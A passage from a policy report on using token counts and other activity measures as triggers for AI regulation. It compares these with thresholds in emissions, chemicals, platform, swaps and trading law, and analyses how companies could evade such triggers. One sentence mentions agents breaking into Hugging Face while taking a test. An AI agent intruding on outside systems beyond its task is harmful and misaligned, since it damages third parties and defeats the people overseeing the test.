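The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which would be tolerable for one GPU. At the same error rate, monitors on all 13,100 chips in the earlier example would produce about 36,000 false alarms a day, so an operator would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating. The result also depends on an honest recording of normal work at the start. When the recording left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for almost all the idle time, which anyone would notice. But if the recording secretly included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

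Kimpson's method could help check whether a company had labeled training as inference. It doesn't count tokens, and nothing in the test suggests that it could distinguish a customer's request from one sent by the company's own agent.

Cryptography could establish which model a provider ran. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given response. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short mathematical certificate that someone can check without repeating the computation. Ansari had rated such proofs as needing years of research, because producing them for large models took far too much extra computation. Anthropic's progress in November may justify a higher rating. For an inference trigger, the proof would confirm how many parameters to use in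 the FLOP formula, but a provider could still prove every response it reports while leaving others out of the total.

### Compared with counting training compute

Training compute has also become harder to count. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, so miscounting the later stages hardly mattered. It matters more now that those stages can use a lot of compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes deciding which activities to count as one of the main difficulties, and proposes seven principles for counting compute in ways that companies can't easily game.

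One of its concerns is that a badly designed count could discourage companies from managing risk. The same could happen with inference. If every token counted, a company that had a second model check its agents' work would move closer to the threshold. A law could avoid this by excluding monitoring from the count, and Dean and Larsen's log already records monitoring separately.

Training compute is still much easier to measure in practice, because one company usually does the training and the total stops growing when training ends. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, often through several companies. Ansari points out that when people run a published model on their own computers, no provider can count their usage.

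For the large providers, though, inference counts may be more exact than training counts. The European Commission accepts training estimates within 30% of the true figure, while a provider that bills by the token needs a much more accurate count. The factor of 3.6 in the caching example comes from an undefined rule, which the law could define. Even if it didn't, the effect would be limited for a fast-growing provider. At the recent growth rate of Google's API traffic, volume grows by a factor of 3.6 in about eleven months, so the loosest and strictest readings would bring the same company under oversight only that far apart.

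A sensible report would give each model's token counts for new input, cached input and output, with internal use and monitoring listed separately. The developer would also provide the average computation per token, in confidence if necessary. Providers already have nearly all of this data for their customers' traffic, but they may have to start recording it for their own agents' work, and an auditor should check those records first.

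## How other sectors chose activity metrics

Even once companies can count tokens reliably, legislators will have to decide how many tokens should trigger a duty, and none of the AI laws described so far contains such a number. Regulators of pollution, chemicals, online platforms and financial markets have been setting activity thresholds for years. They have had to explain where their numbers came from, and some of their early estimates were badly wrong. They have also used volume for different purposes. Climate regulators measure tonnes of carbon dioxide because each tonne adds a little to the harm, while stock market regulators track large share purchases because someone who buys a million shares may be worth knowing about, even though the purchase itself usually harms nobody.

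### Tonnes of greenhouse gas

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected greenhouse gas emissions figures from large industrial sites for every year since 2010. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a refinery warms the climate as much as a tonne from a paper mill. If the EPA knows a site's tonnage, it knows most of what it needs to know about the site's contribution to warming.

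EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2025) gives the main reporting threshold as 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. This unit weights each gas by how much it warms the planet. EPA counts a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a site reaches the threshold by releasing about 893 tonnes of methane. Before 2025 the factor was 25, so a site reached the threshold at 1,000 tonnes of methane. The new factor brought in smaller methane emitters even though the threshold stayed the same.

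Greenhouse gas accounting weights each gas by how much heat it traps, which physicists can measure. A legislator who wanted a token from a strong model to count for more than one from a weak model would need similar weighting factors, but there is no agreed factor for how dangerous a model is.

When EPA wrote its greenhouse gas reporting rule in 2009, it compared annual thresholds of 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. It chose 25,000, which it expected to cover about 85% of national emissions from roughly 10,000 sites. Some kinds of plant, such as cement works, must report at any level of emissions. A site can stop reporting after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes or three below 15,000, so a plant near the threshold doesn't move in and out of the program every year.

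Crossing the threshold triggers only a duty to report. EPA estimates that reporting costs $46 million a year, excluding oil and gas, and that about 5,700 entities are regulated, which works out to roughly $8,000 per entity.

EPA may soon end almost all of the program. In September 2025 it proposed ending the reporting duties for 46 categories of emitter. It argued that the Clean Air Act doesn't require such broad data collection and that the program "is not directly related to a potential regulation", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*. In February 2026 the agency moved the deadline for reports covering 2025 from March 31 to October 30 and put off a decision on the rest of the proposal, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse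 gas reporting requirement*, reports that the agency expected to finish the repeal by October. The duties remain until EPA issues a final rule.

This is not a criticism of the metric. About 8,200 large emitters were reporting, and Chemnick describes the resulting inventory as the most complete in the world. But a duty that only produces data depends on someone in government wanting the data. If legislators asked AI companies for token counts without saying what the counts were for, a later administration could easily argue for dropping them.

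### Tonnes of chemicals

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, dates from 2006. Europe had tens of thousands of substances on the market at the time, and for most of them regulators had little safety data. They couldn't sort the substances by hazard first, because the tests that would reveal the hazard were what the law was meant to produce. Every company already knew how many tonnes it made or imported. (Capability tests have the same problem as a trigger for AI oversight.)

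REACH requires a company to register a substance once it makes or imports a tonne of it in a year, and to supply more safety data in higher volume bands. As Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI, explains, a company in a higher band also has to supply everything the lower bands require.

| Tonnes a year, for each manufacturer or importer | What the band adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties and basic toxicity tests |
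| 10 | Further toxicity tests and a chemical safety report |
| 100 | Proposals for longer tests on animals and the environment |
| 1,000 | Proposals for the most demanding tests, such as long-term studies of reproduction |

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, uses tonnage as an imperfect proxy for exposure, meaning how much of a substance reaches workers, customers and rivers. A plant may make 1,000 tonnes of a substance and consume all of it in sealed equipment, and REACH has lighter rules for such cases.

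A company's duties also depend on how hazardous the substance is. In the lowest tonnage band, according to the Irish regulator HSA, a company registering a substance that was already on the market before REACH has to supply the full set of basic data only if the substance meets criteria that suggest a danger. Otherwise it reports just the physical properties. Companies need permission to use even the smallest amount of some of the most dangerous substances.

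Suppose three companies each handle five tonnes of a different old substance. The first company's substance shows no sign of hazard, so the company reports only basic properties such as melting point and solubility. The second company's substance is a suspected carcinogen, so the company must also provide the toxicity tests. The third company's substance is on the list of those that require permission, which the company would need even for five kilograms. Volume determines how much a company must find out about an ordinary substance, but a substance already known to be dangerous faces stricter requirements even at low volume.

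REACH counts tonnes separately for each company. Ten importers could each bring 900 kilograms of a substance into the European market, nine tonnes in total, and none would have to register it. Röttger and colleagues' proposal for AI avoids this by adding up a model's users across every company that offers it.

A company that grows into the next band must tell the European Chemicals Agency immediately what further information it needs, so the agency learns of the growth before the tests are done. The Commission has revised the tests required in each band since 2006, but the bands have not changed.

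### Users of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines. Lawmakers were worried about illegal content, manipulation of elections, and harm to children and public health. A false rumor can spread further on a site that a tenth of the population visits than on one with 500 visitors. The law set the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU, which was about 10% of the population. The Commission has to adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more, so the threshold stays near 10% without changing every year.

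Platforms publish their own user numbers every six months, averaged over the previous six. Once a service passes the user threshold and the Commission designates it, the company has four months to start assessing and reducing the service's "systemic risks". It must also pay for a yearly independent audit and contribute to the cost of supervision. The law requires this risk assessment only after designation, with no hazard test beforehand.

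In 2025, the EU's General Court decided several of the cases that companies have brought over the count, and each is relevant to drafting a token threshold.

Zalando, an online fashion store, sells its own stock and hosts other sellers, but the Act covers only the hosting. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of the value of sales. On September 3 the court ruled against it. Zalando couldn't tell which of the 83 million had seen other sellers' listings, so the Commission could assume that all of them had. Under an AI law with a similar rule, if a company couldn't separate the tokens used by its monitoring systems from those used by its agents, the regulator could count them all, which would give the company a good reason to keep better logs.

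A week later the Commission lost to Meta and TikTok over its method of estimating user numbers, which partly determine the supervision fee. The court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out the method in individual decisions rather than in a delegated act, a formal type of EU rule that the Parliament and member governments can block. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake. The companies won on procedure, so the ruling isn't evidence that the numbers were wrong. But the choice of counting rule can change a token total severalfold, and after this case a European regulator would be unwise to set that rule in an individual decision.

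Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops don't pose systemic risks. In November the court held that the legislature could reasonably think that shops with more than 45 million users pose such risks, for example by exposing many people to illegal products. The legislature did not have to show that each service above the threshold was dangerous.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA on August 31, 2026. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March. The decision rests on the company's own figures, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that Reddit and Roblox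 joined the list on the same day, bringing it to 28 services.

At least one AI company has already come under heavy duties because of its user count, with no dispute over whether the service was big enough. The process was slow, though, and the new duties start around the end of December, nine months after the period OpenAI measured. OpenAI had declared about 120 million users for ChatGPT's search feature as early as October 2025, well over twice the threshold. A chatbot's user base and its models' capabilities can both double during such a delay.

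The designation also covers ChatGPT as a service, not the models behind it. People who use the same models through another company's app don't count towards ChatGPT's total. Agents don't count either, since only people count under the Act, and platforms may subtract any bots they can identify. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect far-reaching effects on the frontier laboratories' products, but think many of the questions will have to wait for the Commission's supervision.

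### The notional value of swaps

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments calculated on an agreed sum, called the notional amount. Suppose a company agrees to pay a bank 4% a year on $100 million and receive the market interest rate in return. If the market rate turns out to be 4.5%, the bank pays the company the difference of $500,000, and the $100 million itself is never exchanged.

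After the 2008 financial crisis, in which unregulated swaps had tied large institutions together, Congress told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to register and regulate swap dealers but exempt anyone who dealt in only a small quantity. Regulated dealers have substantial duties, including risk management programs, margin (collateral against losses), detailed daily records and rules on how to treat customers. CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018) describes how the agency spent six years deciding what quantity counted as small.

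To decide which firms had to register as swap dealers, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission chose to add up the notional amounts of all the swaps a firm had entered into as a dealer over 12 months, together with those of its unregistered affiliates. In 2012 it set the threshold at $3 billion. Regulators got that figure by taking 0.001% of the estimated size of the American market, a share several commenters had suggested, which implies a market estimate of about $300 trillion. They admitted that they had little data, so the rule started with a temporary threshold of $8 billion and required a staff study before the threshold was due to fall.

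The Commodity Futures Trading Commission twice postponed lowering its swap dealer threshold from $8 billion to $3 billion, moving the date from the end of 2017 to the end of 2019. Most commenters in 2018 opposed the drop, some wanted a higher threshold, and others wanted the drop to go ahead. That November, the agency voted unanimously to make the $8 billion threshold permanent, according to Mondaq's *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission Adopts Permanent $8 Billion Swap Dealer*.

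By then the data suggested that the choice of threshold had little effect on coverage. At $8 billion, about 98% of swap transactions already involved at least one registered dealer, and Mondaq reports that a $3 billion threshold would have added only a small amount. A few large dealers take part in nearly every trade. If a few companies process most of the world's tokens, a legislator could likewise set a high threshold and still cover most inference.

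The staff faced difficulties that also arise in interpreting token counts. Companies reported each swap but not why they had entered into it, so the staff couldn't separate dealing from hedging, which protects a firm against a price change. They had to guess from the type of firm and whether it had traded with at least ten others. For swaps on physical commodities, they couldn't calculate comparable notional amounts because the contracts used so many different units, grades and locations. They counted transactions and trading partners instead.

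Notional value is also a rough measure of danger. A one-month swap on $100 million counts as much as a 30-year one, and two swaps that cancel each other out count double. The agency kept it partly because firms can apply an objective test with little doubt about the result. It made one adjustment for who might be hurt, setting a threshold of only $25 million, or 1/320 of the general threshold, for swaps with "special entities", which include cities and pension funds. An AI law could similarly set a lower user threshold for products aimed at children, as China's measures in effect do when they single out companion apps.

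### Messages per second

European law on high-frequency trading comes closest to counting the actions of agents. High-frequency trading programs send orders to an exchange and change or cancel them within fractions of a second. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Markus Ferber, who steered the EU's new trading law through the European Parliament, cited this "flash crash" as a reason for the rules.

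Pinsent Masons' *EU defines high frequency trading* reports the thresholds the European Commission chose. A firm has a high message rate if it sends at least two messages a second about any single financial instrument on an exchange or similar venue, or at least four a second across all instruments there. A message can be an order, a price quote or a cancellation. Counting trades would have missed most of the activity, because high-frequency trading programs cancel a large share of their orders.

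The rates are averages, so they can miss short bursts. Two messages a second adds up to 61,200 over a trading day of eight and a half hours. A program that sent 10,000 messages in one second and then stopped for the day would stay well below that limit, though its burst might do more damage than a steady stream. An agent that makes a thousand payments in a minute would be just as hard to spot in a monthly total.

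Counting messages also gives an order for one share the same weight as an order for a million, and counting every tool call an agent makes has the same problem. European law addresses this by making the message rate only one of three conditions. The firm must also use equipment designed to cut delays, such as computers placed next to the exchange's own, and its system must decide on individual orders without a person. An agent trigger could similarly count only actions that no person had approved and that took effect outside the company's test systems.

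Firms that meet all three conditions must keep chronological records of every order and cancellation and give them to the regulator on request. Those that trade with their own money must also get a license, even if they would otherwise have been exempt. All firms that use algorithmic trading must have safety controls, including the ability to cancel all orders at once, whatever their message rate. Legislators treated a high rate of activity as a reason for closer supervision in addition to these safeguards.

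Trading venues do much of the counting. Each month, a firm can ask a venue to estimate the firm's average rate over the past year. Companies that provide models could give their customers similar estimates, at least for the tool calls that pass through their systems.

It is less clear why the limits are two and four messages a second rather than, say, five and ten. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, had also offered the Commission a relative test, which would have compared a firm's behavior with that of others in the market. A fixed rate is easier for a firm to check, but it doesn't rise as computers get faster. Ferber himself warned that "if the calibration goes wrong, the regime will be undermined." ESMA returned to message rates in its *Final report on algorithmic trading* (2021), and Britain kept the limit of two messages a second in its own law when it left the EU.

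### Large traders

After share prices fell sharply in October 1987 and October 1989, American investigators had trouble working out who had been trading. Congress responded in 1990 by letting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, make large traders identify themselves. The SEC proposed a threshold of 100,000 shares or $4 million a day in 1991 and a different one in 1994, but adopted neither. It published another proposal in April 2010, and the flash crash two weeks later showed that it still badly needed the information.

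The SEC's final rule, *Large Trader Reporting* (2011), covers anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. The daily figures came to about 0.01% of the market. The SEC adds purchases and sales together, so someone who buys 1.2 million shares in the morning and sells them all in the afternoon has traded 2.4 million, even though they end the day with none. In the SEC's view, heavy trading can move prices whatever the trader ends up holding.

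The duty is small. A large trader files a form describing its business and receives an identification number, which it gives to its brokers. The brokers add the number and the exact time of each trade to their records, which they give to the SEC on request. Brokers must also watch for customers who seem to have passed the threshold without registering. The rule doesn't limit anyone's trading, and the SEC doesn't suggest that large traders are likely to have done anything wrong.

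The SEC estimated that it would cover about 400 traders, which was far too low. Several commenters said there would be more, and the SEC replied that its figure already allowed for infrequent traders and for groups of companies that would register once. About ten years later, SEC's *Supporting Statement* estimated that 9,750 large traders were filing updates each year. The number has probably grown since. SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2024) estimates that updates will take 75,300 hours a year, which would mean about 12,500 traders at the earlier rate of six hours each.

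Market growth explains only part of this. The SEC also misjudged how many people trade enough to reach the thresholds. In February 2026 an individual investor petitioned the SEC to double the thresholds and then adjust them every few years. Khan (2026), in *Petition for Rulemaking to Modernize the Identifying Activity Level Thresholds*, puts average daily volume at 7.8 billion shares in 2011 and 19.4 billion in 2026. The threshold of 2 million shares would now have to be almost 5 million to mark the same fraction of the market. Volume therefore grew about two and a half times, but the number of traders was already 24 times the estimate by the time of the *Supporting Statement*.

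An error of that size would have seriously damaged the swap dealer rule. Here it did little harm because the updates cost each trader only about $1,900 a year, by the SEC's estimate. The SEC also used exemptions to deal with the worst cases. A trader who rarely passes the threshold can become inactive and stop filing, and in 2015 the SEC let some options traders value their trades differently. A regulator setting the first token threshold will have even less data than the SEC had, which is a good reason to attach a duty light enough to do little harm if it covers too many companies.

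The SEC's identification number now also links large traders to entries in the consolidated audit trail, the single database where American exchanges and brokers report their orders and trades. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, reports that the SEC's chair plans to restructure the database and rescind the 2012 rule that created it.

### What a token threshold could borrow

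The table sets out what volume stands for in each regime and what else the law looks at.

| Regime | Threshold | What the volume stands for | What else counts | What crossing it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US greenhouse gas reporting | 25,000 tonnes a year | The harm itself | Each gas has its own weight; some kinds of plant report at any volume | A yearly emissions report |
| EU chemicals law | 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year | Likely exposure | Signs of hazard add duties, in some cases at any volume | Registration, with more safety data in each band |
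| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million users a month | Public exposure | The type of service | Risk assessment and reduction; a yearly audit |
| US swap dealer rule | $8 billion a year | Importance to the market | Only dealing counts; a much lower threshold protects some customers | Registration, margin, risk management and records |
| EU high-frequency trading rule | 2 or 4 messages a second | The pace of automated activity | Fast equipment and no human decision on each order | Order records and, for some firms, a license |
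| US large trader rule | 2 million shares or $20 million a day; ten times as much a month | Who is worth watching | Nothing about the risk of the trades | An identification number and brokers' records |

Most of these laws combine volume with another criterion, but only the two environmental ones adjust for how harmful a given amount is. Tokens, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, vary in harm, since one may be part of a recipe and another part of an attack on a hospital. Total inference therefore can't justify heavy obligations in the way that tonnage might. Regulators could use it as the large trader rule uses trading volume, to identify the heaviest users and make sure that records exist.

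If a legislator applied the SEC's 0.01% threshold to Google's API, which handles about 46 trillion tokens a day, the cutoff would be about 4.6 billion tokens a day. A company running 460 agents would reach it if each agent used 10 million tokens a day. The start-up in the earlier example, with 20,000 agents and 20 billion tokens a day, would be well over it. The start-up would receive an identification number, and every company that provided it with models would attach that number to its records. After an incident, an investigator could ask all of them for the start-up's activity and put it in order. At most 10,000 customers could each account for 0.01% of the traffic at once, so the regulator would know in advance the most it might have to track.

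A threshold set as a percentage of total traffic also adjusts for growth. Google's traffic rose 40% in three months, and at that pace a fixed threshold of 4.6 billion tokens would equal only about 0.003% of the traffic a year later. But a company can't calculate its share of a total it doesn't know. The CFTC thought that regular changes to its threshold would make it harder for firms to plan, and the same would be true here. The regulator could instead publish a fixed number once a year, based on the previous year's traffic, and change it only if traffic had moved by more than a set amount, as the Digital Services Act does with population.

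AI laboratories that run their own models have no outside provider to keep the records. The SEC faced the same problem with brokers that trade for themselves, and it requires them to keep the same records of those trades as of customer trades. This requirement would matter more in an AI law than in securities regulation, because some of the agents most worth tracing run inside the companies that built them.

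For heavier duties, the chemicals law is the better model. A developer could have to report a few figures at a modest volume, run tests with large token budgets at a higher one, and get an outside review of its agents at a higher one still. Evidence of a dangerous capability would trigger the later duties at a lower volume, just as a suspected carcinogen needs more tests at five tonnes than an ordinary solvent does. Some models would need to be examined before anyone used them, which a training compute threshold can require but a volume threshold can't.

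## Whether companies could avoid an activity trigger

A company just above a threshold has a reason to get below it. Cutting back the activity may make people safer, but dividing it up, moving it outside the law's reach or reporting a lower figure probably won't. Economists look for this behavior by checking for bunching, an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold.

### What firms did near other thresholds

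French law adds many duties once a firm has 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee and sending the labor ministry detailed information on staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these duties using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. From this distortion, the researchers calculated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labor. The 2016 revision of the study puts the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely, with workers losing the most.

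The bulge may reflect firms under-reporting their workforce rather than limiting their size. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the number of employees that firms declare on their tax returns, where a wrong figure carries no penalty. When each firm's size was recalculated from payroll records, where mistakes can bring heavy fines, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

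Firms seem to have avoided the obligations by reporting false figures. The share with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared number of employees passed 49, but hardly changed when the real number reached 50. The firms that under-reported also grew about as fast as the others. This casts doubt on the estimate of 3.4% of GDP, which assumes that firms above the threshold obey the law.

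An AI regulator that saw several companies just below a token threshold would likewise not know whether they had limited their inference or misreported it. Billing records could settle the question for customer traffic, as payroll records did in France, but not for inference by a laboratory's own agents.

American banks give better evidence that firms limit their growth to stay below regulatory thresholds. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and stricter rules still on those with more than $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found that banks bunched below both thresholds after the Act but not before it. It found no bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the pattern. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*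 (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) also found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly.

Alvero and colleagues' model shows how far a bank would go to stay below a threshold. A bank is indifferent between shrinking and complying when

cost of the rules, as a share of profit = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

where d is the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. They estimated that the rules starting at $10 billion cost 0.41% of profit, which makes d about 0.093. A bank that would otherwise have grown to anything up to about $11 billion therefore does better by stopping at $10 billion. Shrinking that little is cheap because the last loans a bank makes add hardly any profit. A bank that wanted to be twice the size of the threshold would shrink only if the rules took 15% of its profit. (For a $50 billion bank, Alvero and colleagues put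 the cost of both sets of rules at about $4.2 million a year, well below what banks themselves usually reported.)

If AI providers behaved similarly, only those slightly above a trigger with modest duties would be tempted to limit their activity to avoid it. A provider growing as fast as Google's API traffic, which rose 40% in three months, would add 10% in less than a month. Holding back would therefore delay its duties by only a few weeks unless it gave up most of its growth.

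In 2019 regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with several higher ones and phased in the stricter rules. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found that bunching below $50 billion eased, while new bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Banks still crossed the new thresholds, with five passing $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it. Siedlarek and Wang couldn't study the highest threshold, $700 billion, because only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion. An AI regulator would probably have too few large providers for a bunching study, so it would have to examine each provider's records.

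Thresholds can also make a problem look smaller than it is. American factories must publicly report their releases of a toxic chemical only if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. A factory that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can stop reporting while polluting almost as much as before. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) examined this in Massachusetts, where factories also report how much of each chemical they use and can explain why they stopped reporting. Up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases may have come from factories dropping below the threshold. Sorting factories into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest could misplace them up to 45% of the time.

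The 40% figure is a worst case that assumes factories below the threshold kept releasing as much as in their last report. Many may also have cut their use for reasons unrelated to reporting. Even so, a regulator that collected token counts only from companies above a threshold could see total reported use fall because some companies had stopped reporting.

American businesses must report cash transactions above $10,000, according to The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *Structuring Transactions to Evade Reporting Requirements*. Someone with more than that could avoid a report by splitting the cash into smaller deposits, without changing the total. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes splitting deposits to evade a report a separate offense, punishable by up to five years in prison. The lawyer Combs (2026) explains in *Structuring Transactions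 to Evade Reporting Requirements* that this applies even if the money is lawful. The crime depends on the purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what the shop takes has done nothing wrong.

### What AI companies might do

The main AI laws set no token threshold, so nobody has observed how AI companies respond to one. The likely responses differ in their cost to the company and in whether they make the public safer.

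A developer could avoid the trigger by dividing its traffic among several companies. Suppose the threshold were 137 billion tokens a day for each company that runs a model. The earlier chatbot handles a trillion tokens a day, so if eight unrelated cloud companies each served an equal share, each would handle 125 billion and stay below the threshold. People would receive the same answers, so the risk from use wouldn't fall, and the risk of theft might rise because more companies would hold the model's parameters. The developer would also have to share its revenue with the hosts. Dividing the traffic among its own subsidiaries would be much cheaper, but a law could counter that much more easily.

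The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a critic of such thresholds, describes a similar arrangement in American banking. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets face a cap on the fees they earn from debit cards, so financial technology companies work with smaller partner banks and can keep the higher fees as long as no partner passes $10 billion.

Moving computing to another country would help a company avoid the trigger only if the law counted inference by where the chips are. If the law counted by where the customers are, as the Digital Services Act does, using a data center abroad wouldn't lower the count. Internal work has no customers, so it is easier to move out of the law's reach. An agent in a foreign data center can still rewrite the company's software or break into a server in California, so moving the work wouldn't make it safer, and the regulator might lose access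 to the logs. The company would also have to find chips abroad and adapt its security. That seems too much trouble to avoid filing a few figures, though it might be worthwhile if the obligation could delay a product.

Serving a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one is different because it usually saves money. If the chatbot switched from 100 billion active parameters to 10 billion, a year's inference would fall from 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP to 7.3 × 10^24, below a threshold of 10^25. The number of tokens would not change, so the switch would not avoid a threshold set in tokens. The smaller model would probably be less useful to a skilled attacker, which would reduce some of the risk. But any bias in its answers would reach just as many people, and the larger model would still exist inside the company. Because companies already have commercial reasons to switch, a regulator could hardly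 tell avoidance from ordinary engineering.

If a law didn't count research or monitoring, a company could easily relabel more of its agents' internal work as one of these without changing what the agents did. Dean and Larsen warn that mislabeling can happen even when no one intends to deceive. For example, staff might give every borderline project whichever label is more convenient, so the errors wouldn't cancel out.

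Finally, customers can run a published model themselves, which keeps their use out of the developer's count. A company that sells access to a private model would give up much of its income by publishing it, so few would do so just to avoid a report. More likely, a large user would choose an open model and run thousands of agents on its own chips. This could increase risk, because the developer couldn't watch for misuse or cut off a dangerous customer.

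### The same problem with training compute

Heim and Koessler argued that a training compute trigger is hard to evade because a developer that uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. Most ways of avoiding an activity trigger would not weaken the model. The next table compares the two kinds of trigger.

| Response | Activity count | Training compute | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing use among hosts | Falls for each host | Unchanged | Unchanged, or higher if theft becomes easier |
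| Moving work abroad | Falls if the law counts by the location of the chips | Unchanged, although the regulator may find it harder to check | Unchanged |
| Serving a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs | Falls in FLOP but not in tokens | Often falls, because the EU leaves out the larger model's training | Partly lower |
| Relabeling work | Falls if the law excludes some kinds of work | Can fall, for example if the developer calls part of the training exploratory research | Unchanged |
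| Customers running an open model | Falls for the developer | Unchanged | May rise |

Training compute does better on most rows because moving a model doesn't change how much compute was used to train it. But a training threshold also has loopholes. For example, a developer can enlarge an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute. A developer also sets a model's training compute only once, before release, so it can plan to stay under the threshold. To stay under an activity threshold, a popular service would have to turn customers away every month.

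A law triggered by either measure would be harder to avoid than a law that used only one. A developer that trained an efficient model below the compute threshold would still come under the law if it sold the model widely. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a draft law that Chinese scholars published in March 2024, which would have covered models that reached a certain level of compute, parameters "or scale of use".

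### The burden on safety work

A trigger can also discourage companies from running safeguards that legislators want. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, checking for misuse adds almost a fifth to the compute used to serve customers. A company with the same proportions that used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year to serve customers would pass 10^25 only because of its safeguards, and could get back below the threshold by turning them off.

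Excluding monitoring from the count would remove that temptation. The case for excluding tests is weaker, because a company can test very thoroughly without using much of its allowance, whereas monitoring grows with every customer. Suppose a developer runs 898 hacking tasks, as OpenAI did, and makes ten attempts at each with the full 100 million tokens that the UK AI Security Institute allows. It would use about 900 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 50 trillion a year in the example threshold.

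Excluding tests would also leave out some of the activity most worth counting, such as that of the agents that broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. A sensible rule might exclude models that only read other models' work and flag problems, but count any agent that can run code or use tools, whatever its purpose. Some monitors need tools to investigate, so even this rule would sometimes count safety work.

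Avoiding the trigger could also hurt customers. A company near a user threshold might close its free service, which costs money to run and brings in little. One near a token threshold might shorten its models' reasoning, making their answers worse. The best protection is a duty that costs little. Under Alvero and colleagues' formula, a duty that took 0.01% of profit would give only companies within about 1.4% of the threshold a reason to shrink. Many more would have a reason to shrink if the threshold also triggered a yearly outside audit.

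### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy would be to total the tokens of every company under common control. The Dodd–Frank rules do this with assets, counting a whole banking group's at the level of its top holding company, so a bank can't escape the rules by setting up subsidiaries. Combining affiliates wouldn't affect the eight independent cloud companies, so the regulator would also need a count for each model across all its hosts, like the one Röttger and colleagues propose for users. Only the regulator would see every host's report, so it would have to tell the developer when the model had passed the threshold.

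Averaging makes it harder for a company to avoid the threshold by cutting its activity just before the measurement date. In American bank rules, the threshold for annual stress tests uses average assets over four quarters, while the threshold for the cap on debit card fees uses assets at the end of the calendar year. Suppose a provider handles 160 billion tokens a day for eleven months and then limits its customers to 130 billion a day in December. It would be below the 137 billion threshold at year-end, but its daily average for the year would be 157.5 billion.

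An average lags behind growth. If a provider's daily volume over four quarters is 80, 112, 157 and 220 billion tokens, it passes 137 billion in the third quarter, but its four-quarter average doesn't pass until the fourth. Averaging over a much longer period would delay oversight too long. Askenazy and colleagues note that a French law of 2019 delays some duties until a firm has exceeded the staff threshold for five consecutive years, so that a temporary rise in staff no longer triggers them. Over five years, a provider growing 40% a quarter would become more than 800 times as large.

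A law can deal with companies that hover around the threshold by making it harder to leave the regime than to enter it. Banks that had more than $10 billion in assets in June 2011 had to report to the new consumer protection bureau until they had spent four consecutive quarters below that level. An AI law could also set a lower exit level, perhaps 100 billion tokens a day for a company that had entered at 137 billion. A company could then not escape its duties by briefly cutting service. However, a company whose business had lastingly shrunk would keep its duties for a year or more, and the rule would not affect companies that had never crossed the threshold.

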